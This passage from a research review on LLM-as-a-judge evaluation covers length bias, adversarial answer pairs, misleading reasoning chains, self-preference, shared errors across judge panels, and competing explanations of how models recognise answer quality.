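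Length control narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also moved AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to Chatbot Arena's. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which writes short answers, rose 20 places, while Guanaco-13B, an open model with longer answers, fell 12.

The correction worked less well for some models. With the June 2023 version of GPT-4, length control reduced the gap between concise and detailed answers only from 13.8 percentage points to 12.2. Some of that gap may be deserved, because a brief answer can leave out something useful. The regression can't separate useful length from padding, so it removes whatever part of the verdict correlates with length, on the assumption that none of it should count. Dubois and colleagues point out that the same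 method could control for other features, such as lists, but each one would need a similar assumption.

The newest figures suggest that length bias has almost disappeared, but a recording error could hide it. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict, and the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. However, they showed each pair in both orders, and if a program records the swap even slightly inconsistently, the correlation could be near zero even for a judge that always picks the longer answer.

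| | Longer answer first | Longer answer second |
|---|---|---|
| Length of first answer minus second | +100 | −100 |
| Verdict (+1 if the first answer wins, −1 if the second does) | +1 | −1 |

Both numbers change sign, so the correlation is 1, as it should be for the most biased judge possible. But if the program kept the original difference of +100 for both orders, the verdicts of +1 and −1 would cancel out, and the same judge would get a correlation of 0. The paper's definition of the measure fits both calculations.

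The results give some reason for suspicion. Length affects human judgments of quality too, so even a judge that matched people perfectly would probably show some correlation with length. With about 2,400 pairs, chance would typically move a true correlation of zero by about 0.02, but all 21 judges came closer to zero than that. They all judged the same pairs, so these aren't 21 separate coincidences, but the pattern looks more like opposing effects of length cancelling out than like judges ignoring length. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from a single prompt. Giving the padded lists to current judges would be a more direct test.

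### Answers that look better than they are

A judge can also overrate an answer because it is polished. To test this, Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which one follows the instruction and the other doesn't. Expert annotators agreed on the better answer 94% of the time, so the labels depend much less on taste than the votes in MT-Bench do.

In 319 of the pairs, the researchers tried to make the worse answer look better. For the largest group, they took an instruction and found a similar one that asked for something different. A weak model answered the original and a stronger source answered the similar one. The second answer tends to be better written but responds to the wrong request. For other groups, GPT-4 wrote the altered instruction or a polished but unhelpful answer, or the researchers wrote the pair by hand. They discarded candidates that ChatGPT mostly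 judged correctly, then checked and edited the rest.

GPT-4 picked the right answer in 93.5% of the 100 ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones. ChatGPT did worse than chance on the adversarial pairs, partly because the filtering kept cases that had fooled it. The filtering also makes 73.1% a poor guide to how often GPT-4 errs in normal use. But the results do show that GPT-4 recognised failures to follow instructions in most cases and could still be distracted by a better-looking answer.

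Adding rules to the prompt, such as putting honest execution of the instruction first, recovered some of the loss, raising GPT-4's accuracy on the adversarial pairs to 80.8%. Asking for reasoning as well lowered it to 76.6%. Training can also help. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter judge partly on examples that varied order, length and formatting without changing the meaning. Its agreement with human labels on one test rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Without the training stage aimed at surface cues, it still reached 75.7%, so most of the gain came from the other stages.

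Reasoning models have created a new way for fluent text to mislead a judge, because a designer may show the judge a model's reasoning in the hope that it will reveal mistakes. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested this with factual questions that Qwen3-8B had answered with only 23.2% accuracy. The table shows the share of answers that each judge accepted as correct.

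| Judge | Answer only | Answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% |

The reasoning led weaker judges to accept answers too readily, but it helped two of the stronger ones find errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% with it. On questions that require combining several facts, however, the same model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.4% because it rejected more correct answers. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers.

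The same readiness to accept answers can look like an improvement on easy maths problems. Qwen3-8B had solved 94% of them correctly, so when the reasoning led the judge to accept almost every answer, the judge's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. Any judge that accepts nearly everything will score well on a test set with few wrong answers, so a high score there doesn't show that the judge can detect errors.

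Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The answers stayed the same, but GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the start and to 39.2% when they came at the end. The judges therefore respond to how smoothly the reasoning reads as well as whether it supports the answer.

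People can also design outputs to get undeservedly high scores from a judge, so a bias that does little harm in private testing may matter more once the judge's scores determine a public ranking.

### A judge's own writing

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs beyond what their quality warrants. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 points higher than people gave it, and Claude gave itself one 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to establish a bias.

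In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether judges favour their own texts because they recognise them. They used summaries of news articles by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. Shown two summaries, GPT-4 correctly identified its own 73.5% of the time. The judges also preferred their own summaries, and in each pair of judges, at least one must have overrated itself. For example, if GPT-4 gives its summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's, they can't both be right because the chances add up to more than 100%.

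The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After 500 examples, both were right more than 90% of the time. Versions that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear. But models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or number of vowels of two texts, fell along the same line. This makes the relationship look robust, but also suggests that recognition and preference might both result from something else that training changes, such as how confidently the model chooses.

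Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offered a different explanation based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Text in a familiar style has low perplexity, and this usually includes the model's own text. They found that most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. A judge might therefore favour its own answers without recognising them as its own. Both explanations could be true, since a model could plausibly also use familiarity to recognise its own writing.

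Wataoka and colleagues couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score in their study. GPT-4 agreed with Chatbot Arena visitors 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The bias score is the difference between these rates, 0.520.

The score of 0.520 is weak evidence of bias, because a completely fair judge could get nearly the same score. Suppose GPT-4's answer is really better in 90% of pairs, and visitors vote for the better answer 90% of the time. Half of the votes against GPT-4 are then correct (0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of all votes) and half are mistaken (0.9 × 0.1 = 9%). A judge that always picks the better answer agrees with only half of the votes against GPT-4 but with 99% of the votes for it, so its bias score is 0.49. These numbers are invented, but visitors did prefer GPT-4's answer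 in 88% of the pairs used to calculate the real score.

### Separating bias from quality

Later studies try to remove the effect of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a model gives its own answer and subtracts an independent "gold" judgment of that answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank from outside judges. These methods don't penalize a model for rating its own excellent answers highly, but they depend on the outside judgments being fair.

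Researchers often look for self-preference in cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the competing answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model that got a question wrong is likely to be a poor judge of answers to it, whoever wrote them. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge voted for that answer just as often, its votes reflected difficulty judging the answers rather than a preference for its own.

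The results varied widely between models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of being better, and other models' wrong answers almost the same chance. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0% chance and other models' 42.7%, a difference of 19.3 points. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline. On both sets of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior summaries.

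The average was 10.4%, but Llama 3.3 70B still had an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU, and the bias tended to be greater in larger models. The baseline could also remove some real bias. If the substitute answer comes from a related model with a similar style, the judge may favour it for the same reason it favours its own.

Telling a judge who wrote an answer can create a bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a task where judges rated selections instead of written answers, so that writing style couldn't reveal the source. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told the source. Scores rose when a label attributed a selection to the judge itself and fell when a label attributed it to someone else, whether or not the label was true. Removing names from the material is an easy precaution, although it can't hide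 a familiar style.

### Related models and shared errors

A judge can be biased towards answers it didn't write. Developers often use a strong model to generate training data for a smaller "student" model, which then picks up some of its habits. If the strong model, or a close relative, later judges the student, it may reward those habits. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied three relationships between the data generator and the judge: they are the same model, one inherits from the other, or they belong to the same family. Judges favoured the related student models, and the paper describes this bias as harder to detect than previously identified ones. Excluding a judge's own answers isn't enough to prevent it, and an outsider may not know which model generated the training data.

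Judges can also share mistakes without favouring anyone, which limits what a second opinion is worth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimated how many independent judges would carry as much information as a panel of nine. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of votes from n judges is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The number of independent votes a panel provides depends on ρ, the average correlation between its judges' errors, and falls from one vote per judge at ρ = 0 to a single vote for the whole panel at ρ = 1. Here ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the test, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some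 of those items may have had wrong labels, which would also make all the judges appear wrong at once.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, found similar figures. Its panel of 21 combinations of judge model and prompt was worth about 2.6 independent votes, though it still did better than any of its members. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

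*RoPoLL* (2026) puts the limit even lower, at 1.4 to 2 effective judges, but it bases this estimate on correlations between the judges' scores. Two excellent judges should give similar scores because they are measuring the same quality, so correlated scores are less worrying than correlated errors. The formula probably makes those panels look worse than they are.

### Mixed panels

The usual remedy for one model's peculiarities is to combine judges from different families. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, tried this with three fairly small models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On questions with reference answers, the panel's verdicts matched human judgments more closely than GPT-4's did on all three datasets, at about a seventh of the cost. The gap was largest on Natural Questions, a set of questions from web searches, where the panel's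 kappa was 0.763 and GPT-4's was 0.627. Part of that gap came from GPT-4's prompt, since telling the model not to overthink raised its kappa to 0.725.

The panel was barely better than its best member. Claude 3 Haiku alone reached 0.749 on Natural Questions, and it beat the panel slightly on another dataset. But no single judge was best on every dataset, so a panel is useful when a designer doesn't know which judge to trust. The gap between the panel's accuracy scores and the human ones also varied less from system to system. On one set of questions, the standard deviation of that gap was 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

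A panel of judges from different model families reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. Suppose three judges, each from a different family, add six points to systems from their own family. After averaging, those systems gain two points each, and a system from a fourth family gains nothing. The comparison among the three families is fair, but the fourth family's system is at a disadvantage. A designer can avoid this by leaving out any judge from the same family as a system under test, if enough good judges remain.

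Averaging also can't correct a preference that all the judges share. If every judge on a panel favors polished answers, a unanimous vote for the more polished one adds little evidence beyond a single judge's verdict, and a mistake won't show up as disagreement within the panel. Finding such errors requires items with known answers or careful human labels.

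## Why can a model recognise quality at all?

Most judging prompts barely describe what makes an answer good, so much of a judge's standard must come from the model itself. There are five main explanations of what that standard is and how a prompt brings it out. Each implies different results when the model, the prompt or the answers change.

| Explanation | Why the judge gets it right | What to expect if this is the main reason |
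|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Good text is text the model predicts well | The probability of a text should match human ratings about as well as a prompted score does |
| Preference training | Developers trained the model on human preferences, and the prompt calls them up | A model should judge much better after this training than before it |
| Easier checking | Recognising a good answer takes less ability than producing one | A model should often judge answers correctly even when it can't answer the question |
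| Instruction following | The model applies the criteria in the prompt | Reversing a criterion should reverse the verdict |
| Calibration | Good wording removes a skew towards one verdict | Prompts that produce balanced verdicts should agree better with people |

### Familiarity

A language model learns to predict text, and much of its training text is competently written. It therefore tends to assign a lower probability to a sentence with a grammatical mistake than to the corrected version. If a model relies on this probability when judging, a high score mainly means that the text resembles what the model would predict.

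Perplexity measures this:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token | task, earlier tokens))

T is the number of tokens in the text, and the sum runs over all of them. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. A lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model.

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared perplexity with three prompts of increasing detail. With the generic prompt, the model rated the quality of a response from 1 (bad) to 5 (very good). The next prompt added the name of a criterion, such as "Logicality", without defining it. The full rubric added a definition and a description of each score. For logicality, a story full of absurdities would get a 1, and one that obeyed common sense throughout would get a 5. None of the prompts included a reference answer.

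The study tested seven models on eight datasets with human ratings for 34 criteria, and averaged 20 sampled scores for each text. The table shows Pearson correlations with the human ratings. The last column shows the average for Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-3 and Mistral, the four models tested in every condition.

| Method | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B | Mistral | Four open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
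| Perplexity, no prompt | not available | 0.295 | 0.324 | 0.299 |
| Generic prompt | 0.414 | 0.299 | 0.261 | 0.285 |
| Criterion named | 0.468 | 0.349 | 0.259 | 0.317 |
| Full rubric | 0.469 | 0.367 | 0.311 | 0.341 |

On average, perplexity matched human judgments slightly better than the generic prompt did, and not much worse than the full rubric. Prometheus-2, a model trained specifically for evaluation, reached 0.333 through perplexity but only 0.266 through its verdicts. For GPT-4 Turbo, naming the criterion helped a little, and defining it added almost nothing.

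These averages combine criteria with very different results. For criteria about how well a response is written and presented, the average correlation was 0.51 for perplexity and 0.44 for prompting. The next table shows some of these criteria, averaged over the models.

| Criterion | Perplexity | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.731 | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.341 |
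| Completeness | 0.764 | 0.708 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Fluency | 0.430 | 0.310 | 0.314 | 0.312 |
| Naturalness | 0.274 | 0.454 | 0.458 | 0.466 |
| Insightfulness | 0.266 | 0.327 | 0.444 | 0.339 |

Perplexity also had a correlation of exactly 1.000 with human ratings of harmlessness, while the generic prompt reached 0.486 and the full rubric 0.928. Murugadoss and colleagues suggest that this reflects how strongly developers train models not to write harmful text. But a perfect correlation is hard to believe, because it requires every text to fall exactly on a straight line when ratings are plotted against perplexity. Any two points lie on a straight line, so the most likely cause is that very few texts had a harmlessness rating.

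Familiarity can't explain everything judges do. A text has only one perplexity under a given model, whatever the criterion, so perplexity can't match separate ratings for fluency and logic unless those ratings rise and fall together. Perplexity was nearly useless for groundedness, which concerns whether a chatbot's reply uses the information it was given. Its correlations were between 0.007 and 0.108 for the four open models, while Llama 3 70B reached 0.301 with a generic prompt. Familiarity also offers little help on JudgeBench, where both answers in a pair come from the same model, yet the best judges almost always pick the right one.

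The readability result counts against the idea that a judge only reports how familiar a text is. If it did, its verdicts should match people about as well as its perplexity does, but the verdicts reached only 0.341 with the full rubric, compared with 0.731 for perplexity. The model's probabilities contained information about readability that its verdicts mostly did not reflect. Familiarity still seems to influence verdicts, and some of that influence is a bias, since Wataoka and colleagues found that most open judges favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did.

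### Preference training

A chatbot usually starts as a base model trained to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to write the kind of answers people prefer. A model trained to write these answers might also be able to recognise them. If so, a judging prompt would only need to make the model use an ability it already has.

There is a precise sense in which preference training puts a scoring function into a model. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the standard objective for training with a reward. The new model f should maximise the average of

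r(x, y) − β log( f(y | x) / f₀(y | x) )

Here x is the request, y is an answer, r is the reward, and f₀ is the model before training. The second term penalises the new model for moving away from the old one, and β controls how heavily. The best possible solution multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward:

f(y | x) = f₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

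r(x, y) = β log( f(y | x) / f₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

We can therefore recover the reward by comparing the two models' probabilities. Z(x) is hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given request, so it cancels when we compare the rewards of two answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training on preference labels, uses this fact. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. With the reward written in terms of the two models, this becomes

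P(y₁ preferred) = σ( β log( f(y₁ | x) / f₀(y₁ | x) ) − β log( f(y₂ | x) / f₀(y₂ | x) ) )

Training adjusts f to maximise the probability of the recorded preferences. The quantity β log(f/f₀), called the implicit reward, takes the place of a separate reward model.

An answer can have a high implicit reward without being especially familiar. Suppose β is 0.1 and the two models give two answers these log-probabilities:

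| | Before training | After training | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | −46 | −40 | 0.6 |
| Answer B | −36 | −35 | 0.1 |

Answer B is more probable under both models, so a judge that relied on total probability would choose it. But training raised the probability of A more than that of B, so A has the higher implicit reward, and there is a 62% chance that a person would prefer it.

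This shows that a tuned model contains information about preferences, but not that a judging prompt makes the model use it. Computing the implicit reward requires the probabilities of the whole answer under two models, whereas a prompted judge reads the answer once and writes a digit or a letter. This output may reflect the implicit reward, but that is a conjecture, and the derivation does not guarantee it.

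Preference training can't be necessary for every kind of judging. Song and colleagues used base models in their main experiments to avoid the effects of later training. With four worked examples in the prompt, the medium-sized and large models could tell right from wrong solutions to maths problems better than chance. The results were noisier when they repeated some of the tests with tuned models. But maths has correct answers, so these experiments don't show whether a base model can also tell which travel blog post people will like.

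Other evidence is indirect. Human feedback didn't make text-davinci-003 better at GPTScore than an older model, but GPTScore rates a text by its probability instead of asking the model for a verdict. The finding that judges agree more closely with lay people than with experts fits the preference-training explanation better. If most training labels come from people without specialist knowledge, a judge trained on those labels should share their standards. This is also conjecture, because ordinary web text could teach the same standards.

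### Checking and producing

People can often recognise a good solution that they couldn't have found themselves. If the same is true of language models, a model can usefully judge answers that are as good as its own or better.

Song and colleagues define a generation-verification gap to measure this:

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

J(f) is the average quality of the answers that model f writes, and J(f filtered by g) is the average quality of those that judge g accepts. The same model can be both f and g. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are correct. As a judge, it accepts 30 of the correct answers and 20 of the 60 wrong ones. Accuracy is 40% across all the answers and 30/50 = 60% across the accepted ones, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

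The gap is positive whenever a judge passes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. A positive gap shows that the verdicts add information, but the judge can still make many mistakes.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. In the example, that is 20/60, or 33%. They sampled 128 answers to each question and found that the smallest models mostly couldn't improve their own maths answers by filtering them. When judges reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap rose steadily with the amount of computation used to train the base model. Stronger judges also produced a larger gap when the writer stayed the same. With the same judge, the gap was smaller for stronger writers, probably because their mistakes were harder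 to spot.

Sudoku is a standard example of a puzzle that is easier to check than to solve. On 288 four-by-four puzzles, Qwen-2 72B was right in 8.8% of its attempts, and filtering raised this by 17 points, to about 26%. For the three smaller Qwen-2 models, the gain was practically zero. Checking a grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, but a model still has to do this correctly, so a task that is easy to check in theory may be too hard for a particular judge.

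On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, even though the largest answered 41% of them correctly. Song and colleagues reason that a model either learned a fact or didn't, so checking its own answer adds little.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, came to a different conclusion by teaching models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. They used 25 facts in each of six subjects and wrote ten training sentences for each fact. Throughout training, they tested whether eight open models could state the facts and whether they could recognise true and false versions. The models consistently learned to recognise the facts before they could state them. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to state the facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

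Similar patterns appeared in real data. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time. When asked whether a given score was correct, it accepted correct scores 80% of the time and rejected incorrect ones 88% of the time. These figures exaggerate the advantage of checking, because a yes-or-no question is easier to guess. Suppose instead that the model had to choose between a right score and a wrong one. If it remembered half of the scores and guessed the rest, it would choose correctly 75% of the time. If it checked both scores at the measured rates, and the two verdicts were independent, it would accept only the right one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2% of the time. With guesses in the remaining cases, it would be right 84% of the time, so checking adds about nine points beyond what the model can recall.

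The two studies' results probably differ because they used different wrong answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false versions themselves, while Song and colleagues had models check answers they had just written. A model's own mistakes are answers to which it already gave a high probability, so they should be harder for it to reject. The gap between recognising a fact and stating it also depends on how often the fact appeared in training. The gap is small for facts that appeared rarely, because the model can neither state nor recognise them, and also for facts that appeared often.

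One weakness of recognition is that a judge may accept an outdated answer that it would no longer write. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models began to state the new version but often still accepted the old one as true. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a milder form of this with music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the given position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting another song from the top ten.

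### Questions the judge can't answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that models are far worse at judging answers to questions they can't answer themselves. If checking were generally much easier than producing, they should do nearly as well on those questions. The researchers collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in maths, reasoning, business and finance, and had three analysts mark each answer as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then acted as judges. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the judges and the analysts when the judges had to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

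| Judge | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, human reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.56 |

Giving the judges a human-written reference answer removed most of the drop in accuracy on questions they get wrong. The drop therefore can't be due only to those questions being harder for everyone to judge, though they may be. The judges could compare an answer with the right one, but without the reference they didn't have the right one.

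When GPT-4o had answered a question wrongly, showing it its own reference answer lowered its kappa from 0.30 to 0.16. MT-Bench has the same risk, since Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of GPT-4's 40 reference answers for maths and reasoning were wrong or inconsistent. References written by GPT-4o worked about as well as human ones once people had confirmed they were correct.

These results limit the claim that checking is easier, but they don't refute it. If chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.30 means GPT-4o picked the right answer about 65% of the time on questions it had got wrong. That is better than guessing, but far below its 89% on questions it had got right. Some of the 65% may come from questions GPT-4o would have answered correctly on another attempt. Phi-4 did no better than chance on questions it had got wrong.

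Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench on the same link between solving and judging, assuming that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Murugadoss and colleagues suspect that solving ability also matters when a model judges logical correctness. On that criterion, GPT-4's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.68, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B and 0.33 for Phi-3. All the models except GPT-4 gave mostly high scores, even to illogical answers.

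How much a judge needs to be able to solve a task probably depends on how the answer can be checked. A judge can check a completed sudoku grid without solving the puzzle. Checking a company valuation often requires repeating much of the calculation, so a judge that would make a mistake in the calculation is likely to make it again in the check. Facts lie in between, since a model can recognise some that it can't recall. This division is conjecture, but it fits all the results above.

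### Following the stated criteria

The simplest explanation is that judges follow the prompt. A sensible verdict under a sensible criterion could have other explanations, because a well-written answer is often also familiar, popular and correct. An unusual or reversed criterion is a better test, because the judge must set aside its usual standard to follow it.

Most verdicts stayed the same in Bagaria and colleagues' reversal test, which counts against instruction following, although their judge was a small model. In a related test, Krumdick and colleagues gave judges wrong reference answers. A judge that followed its reference strictly would reject every correct answer, and the judges did reject many more correct answers than usual. An unrelated reference didn't have this effect, so the judges were responding to the reference's content, not just its presence.

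Judges given wrong references still accepted some correct answers, mostly because of reasoning errors, such as stating that an answer agreed with the reference when it didn't. In other cases, a judge identified the reference as wrong and overruled it. This is useful if the designer made a mistake, but it also means that a judge may replace the designer's standard with its own.

Rubrics should matter most where the judge's usual standard doesn't fit the task, and Murugadoss and colleagues' results are mostly consistent with this. A full rubric helped most with criteria about how engaging a text is, such as surprise and empathy. On one collection of generated stories, the average correlation rose from 0.193 with the generic prompt to 0.340 with the full rubric, compared with a rise from 0.345 to 0.376 on news summaries in SummEval. Criteria written for the individual request also gave a large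 benefit in the BiGGen-Bench ablations.

These gains show that judges use at least some of what a rubric contains, but not that they would apply a rubric that rewards answers they would normally mark down. Murugadoss and colleagues left that question to future work. Such rubrics matter in practice because a company may want very short answers, or a teacher may want a tutor that withholds the solution.

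### Balanced verdicts

Two prompts with the same meaning can give quite different results. In *Fairer Preferences Elicit Improved Human-Aligned Large Language Model Judgments*, Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 paraphrase an instruction for comparing two texts, then gave each version to Llama 3 8B as the judge. With some versions, the judge chose answer A much more often than answer B. Its verdicts matched people's most often when they were split about evenly between A and B, and less often as the split became more lopsided in either direction.

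Simple arithmetic explains part of this. If the better answer is in position A half of the time and a judge chooses A 80% of the time, at least 30% of its verdicts must be wrong. In general, its accuracy can't exceed

1 − |share of A verdicts − 1/2|

A skew therefore limits how good a judge can be. An even split doesn't make a judge good, though, because a coin flip also splits evenly and contains no information about quality.

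Zhou and colleagues turned balance into a score for choosing prompts:

fairness = −(1/J) Σ | 1/J − p_j |

J is the number of possible verdicts and p_j is the share of cases that receive verdict j. With two verdicts, an 80–20 split scores −0.3 and an even split scores 0, the maximum. The ZEPO method has a language model paraphrase the current prompt, tests the new versions on pairs that need no human labels, keeps the one whose verdicts are most evenly split, and repeats.

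Across eight criteria for news summaries, ZEPO raised the average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.18 to 0.35 for Mistral 7B and from 0.35 to 0.45 for Llama 3 8B. The clearest case is Mistral's judgment of coherence in SummEval, where the correlation rose from 0.06 with the original comparison prompt to 0.29 with the fairest wording. Mistral reached 0.23 when it scored summaries one at a time, so it could already recognise coherence to some extent, but the original comparison prompt didn't elicit this ability.

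A simple model makes the role of wording clearer. Suppose a judge picks answer A whenever

q_A − q_B + b > 0

where q_A and q_B are its estimates of the answers' quality and b is a push towards A that has nothing to do with quality. On this account, a better prompt brings b closer to zero and leaves the estimates alone. Calibration can then explain why one prompt works better than another, but not how the model estimates quality in the first place.

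The wording of a prompt seems to affect more than the model's bias towards one answer position. Averaging the probabilities over both orders of the answers cancels most of that bias, and on one set of summaries it helped more than rewording did. Llama 3 8B's average correlation was 0.48 with the original prompt, 0.56 with the fairest wording, 0.61 with averaging and 0.64 with both. But in a test on SummEval, the correlation for coherence still ranged from 0.26 to 0.43 across paraphrases after averaging. Some wordings may specify the task more clearly and so improve the model's estimates of quality. That could also be why ChatGPT's bare scores improved when Chiang and Lee asked a full question, but neither experiment tests this explanation.

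Balance is also a poor guide outside pairwise comparison. Zhou and colleagues assume that every verdict should be equally common, which is reasonable for two answers in random order but not for scores from 1 to 5, or for pass/fail verdicts on a chatbot that is nearly always right. Both of their judges were small. The strongest judges of 2026 change few verdicts when the answers swap places, so better wording has less skew to remove.

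### Which explanations can be true together

These five explanations are compatible. Familiarity, learned preferences and an attempt to solve the task could all contribute to a judge's estimate of quality. The criteria could affect how much each of them counts, and the prompt's wording could add or remove a skew. This combined account is a conjecture that fits the evidence. If it is right, the useful question is how much each factor contributes to the judgment on a given task.

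For **fluency and readability**, familiarity may be enough, and a long rubric adds little. For **general helpfulness or taste**, preference training is the most natural explanation, although the evidence for it is the least direct. For **maths, code and specialist facts**, a judge needs to solve the problem, recognise the answer or see a reliable reference. Judging by **unusual criteria** depends most on instruction following, because neither familiarity nor common preferences would give the right verdict. Calibration matters for any of these tasks if the judge leans towards one verdict.

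Song and colleagues' results also make it unlikely that models have a single sense of quality that every prompt measures equally well. When a model labelled answers correct or incorrect, its verdicts generally correlated only weakly with those it gave when asked to reason and then score them. Keeping only the answers that passed several kinds of check usually improved the results. Each verdict was a single sample, so random variation accounts for some of the disagreement, but different prompts seem to draw on partly different information.

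Familiarity and preference training are especially hard to separate. The equation for the tuned model can also be written as

log f(y | x) = log f₀(y | x) + r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

The probability of an answer under a tuned model thus depends on both how familiar the answer was to the model before preference training and its reward. When perplexity under such a model matches human ratings, either factor could explain the match. Murugadoss and colleagues describe their perplexity score as a measure of similarity to the training data, but for models with preference training it may also measure how much people would like the answer.

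### Experiments that would separate them

Comparing the same model before and after preference training would help to separate familiarity from learned preferences. Researchers could have the tuned model compare pairs of answers, then calculate each answer's implicit reward and its perplexity under the base model. If the verdicts matched the implicit reward even when the other answer was more probable under the base model, preference training would be the better explanation. Both versions would need worked examples in the prompt, since the base model might otherwise fail only because of the format.

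A stronger test would be to train one copy of a base model on labels that favour brief answers and another on labels that favour detailed ones, then have both judge answers on new topics. If prompts call up learned preferences, the two copies should disagree under a generic prompt. A rubric that rewards brevity should make them agree if they follow instructions. If they still disagreed, the training would be overriding the rubric.

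A judge given a reversed criterion, such as preferring the clumsier answer, might fail to apply it simply because the task is strange. Testing the judge on an arbitrary criterion, such as preferring the answer that mentions more animals, controls for this. If the judge can apply the arbitrary criterion but keeps choosing the more polished answer under the reversed one, the failure is due to interference from its usual standard, not an inability to follow strange criteria.

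Researchers could test how far judging depends on solving by extending Davidson and colleagues' method from single facts to longer answers. They could teach a model the facts needed for a set of questions and test it as a judge throughout training. If its judgments improved while it still couldn't produce the answers, recognition would be enough for judging. If they improved only once it could, that would suggest more strongly that Krumdick and colleagues' result reflects a need to solve the question.

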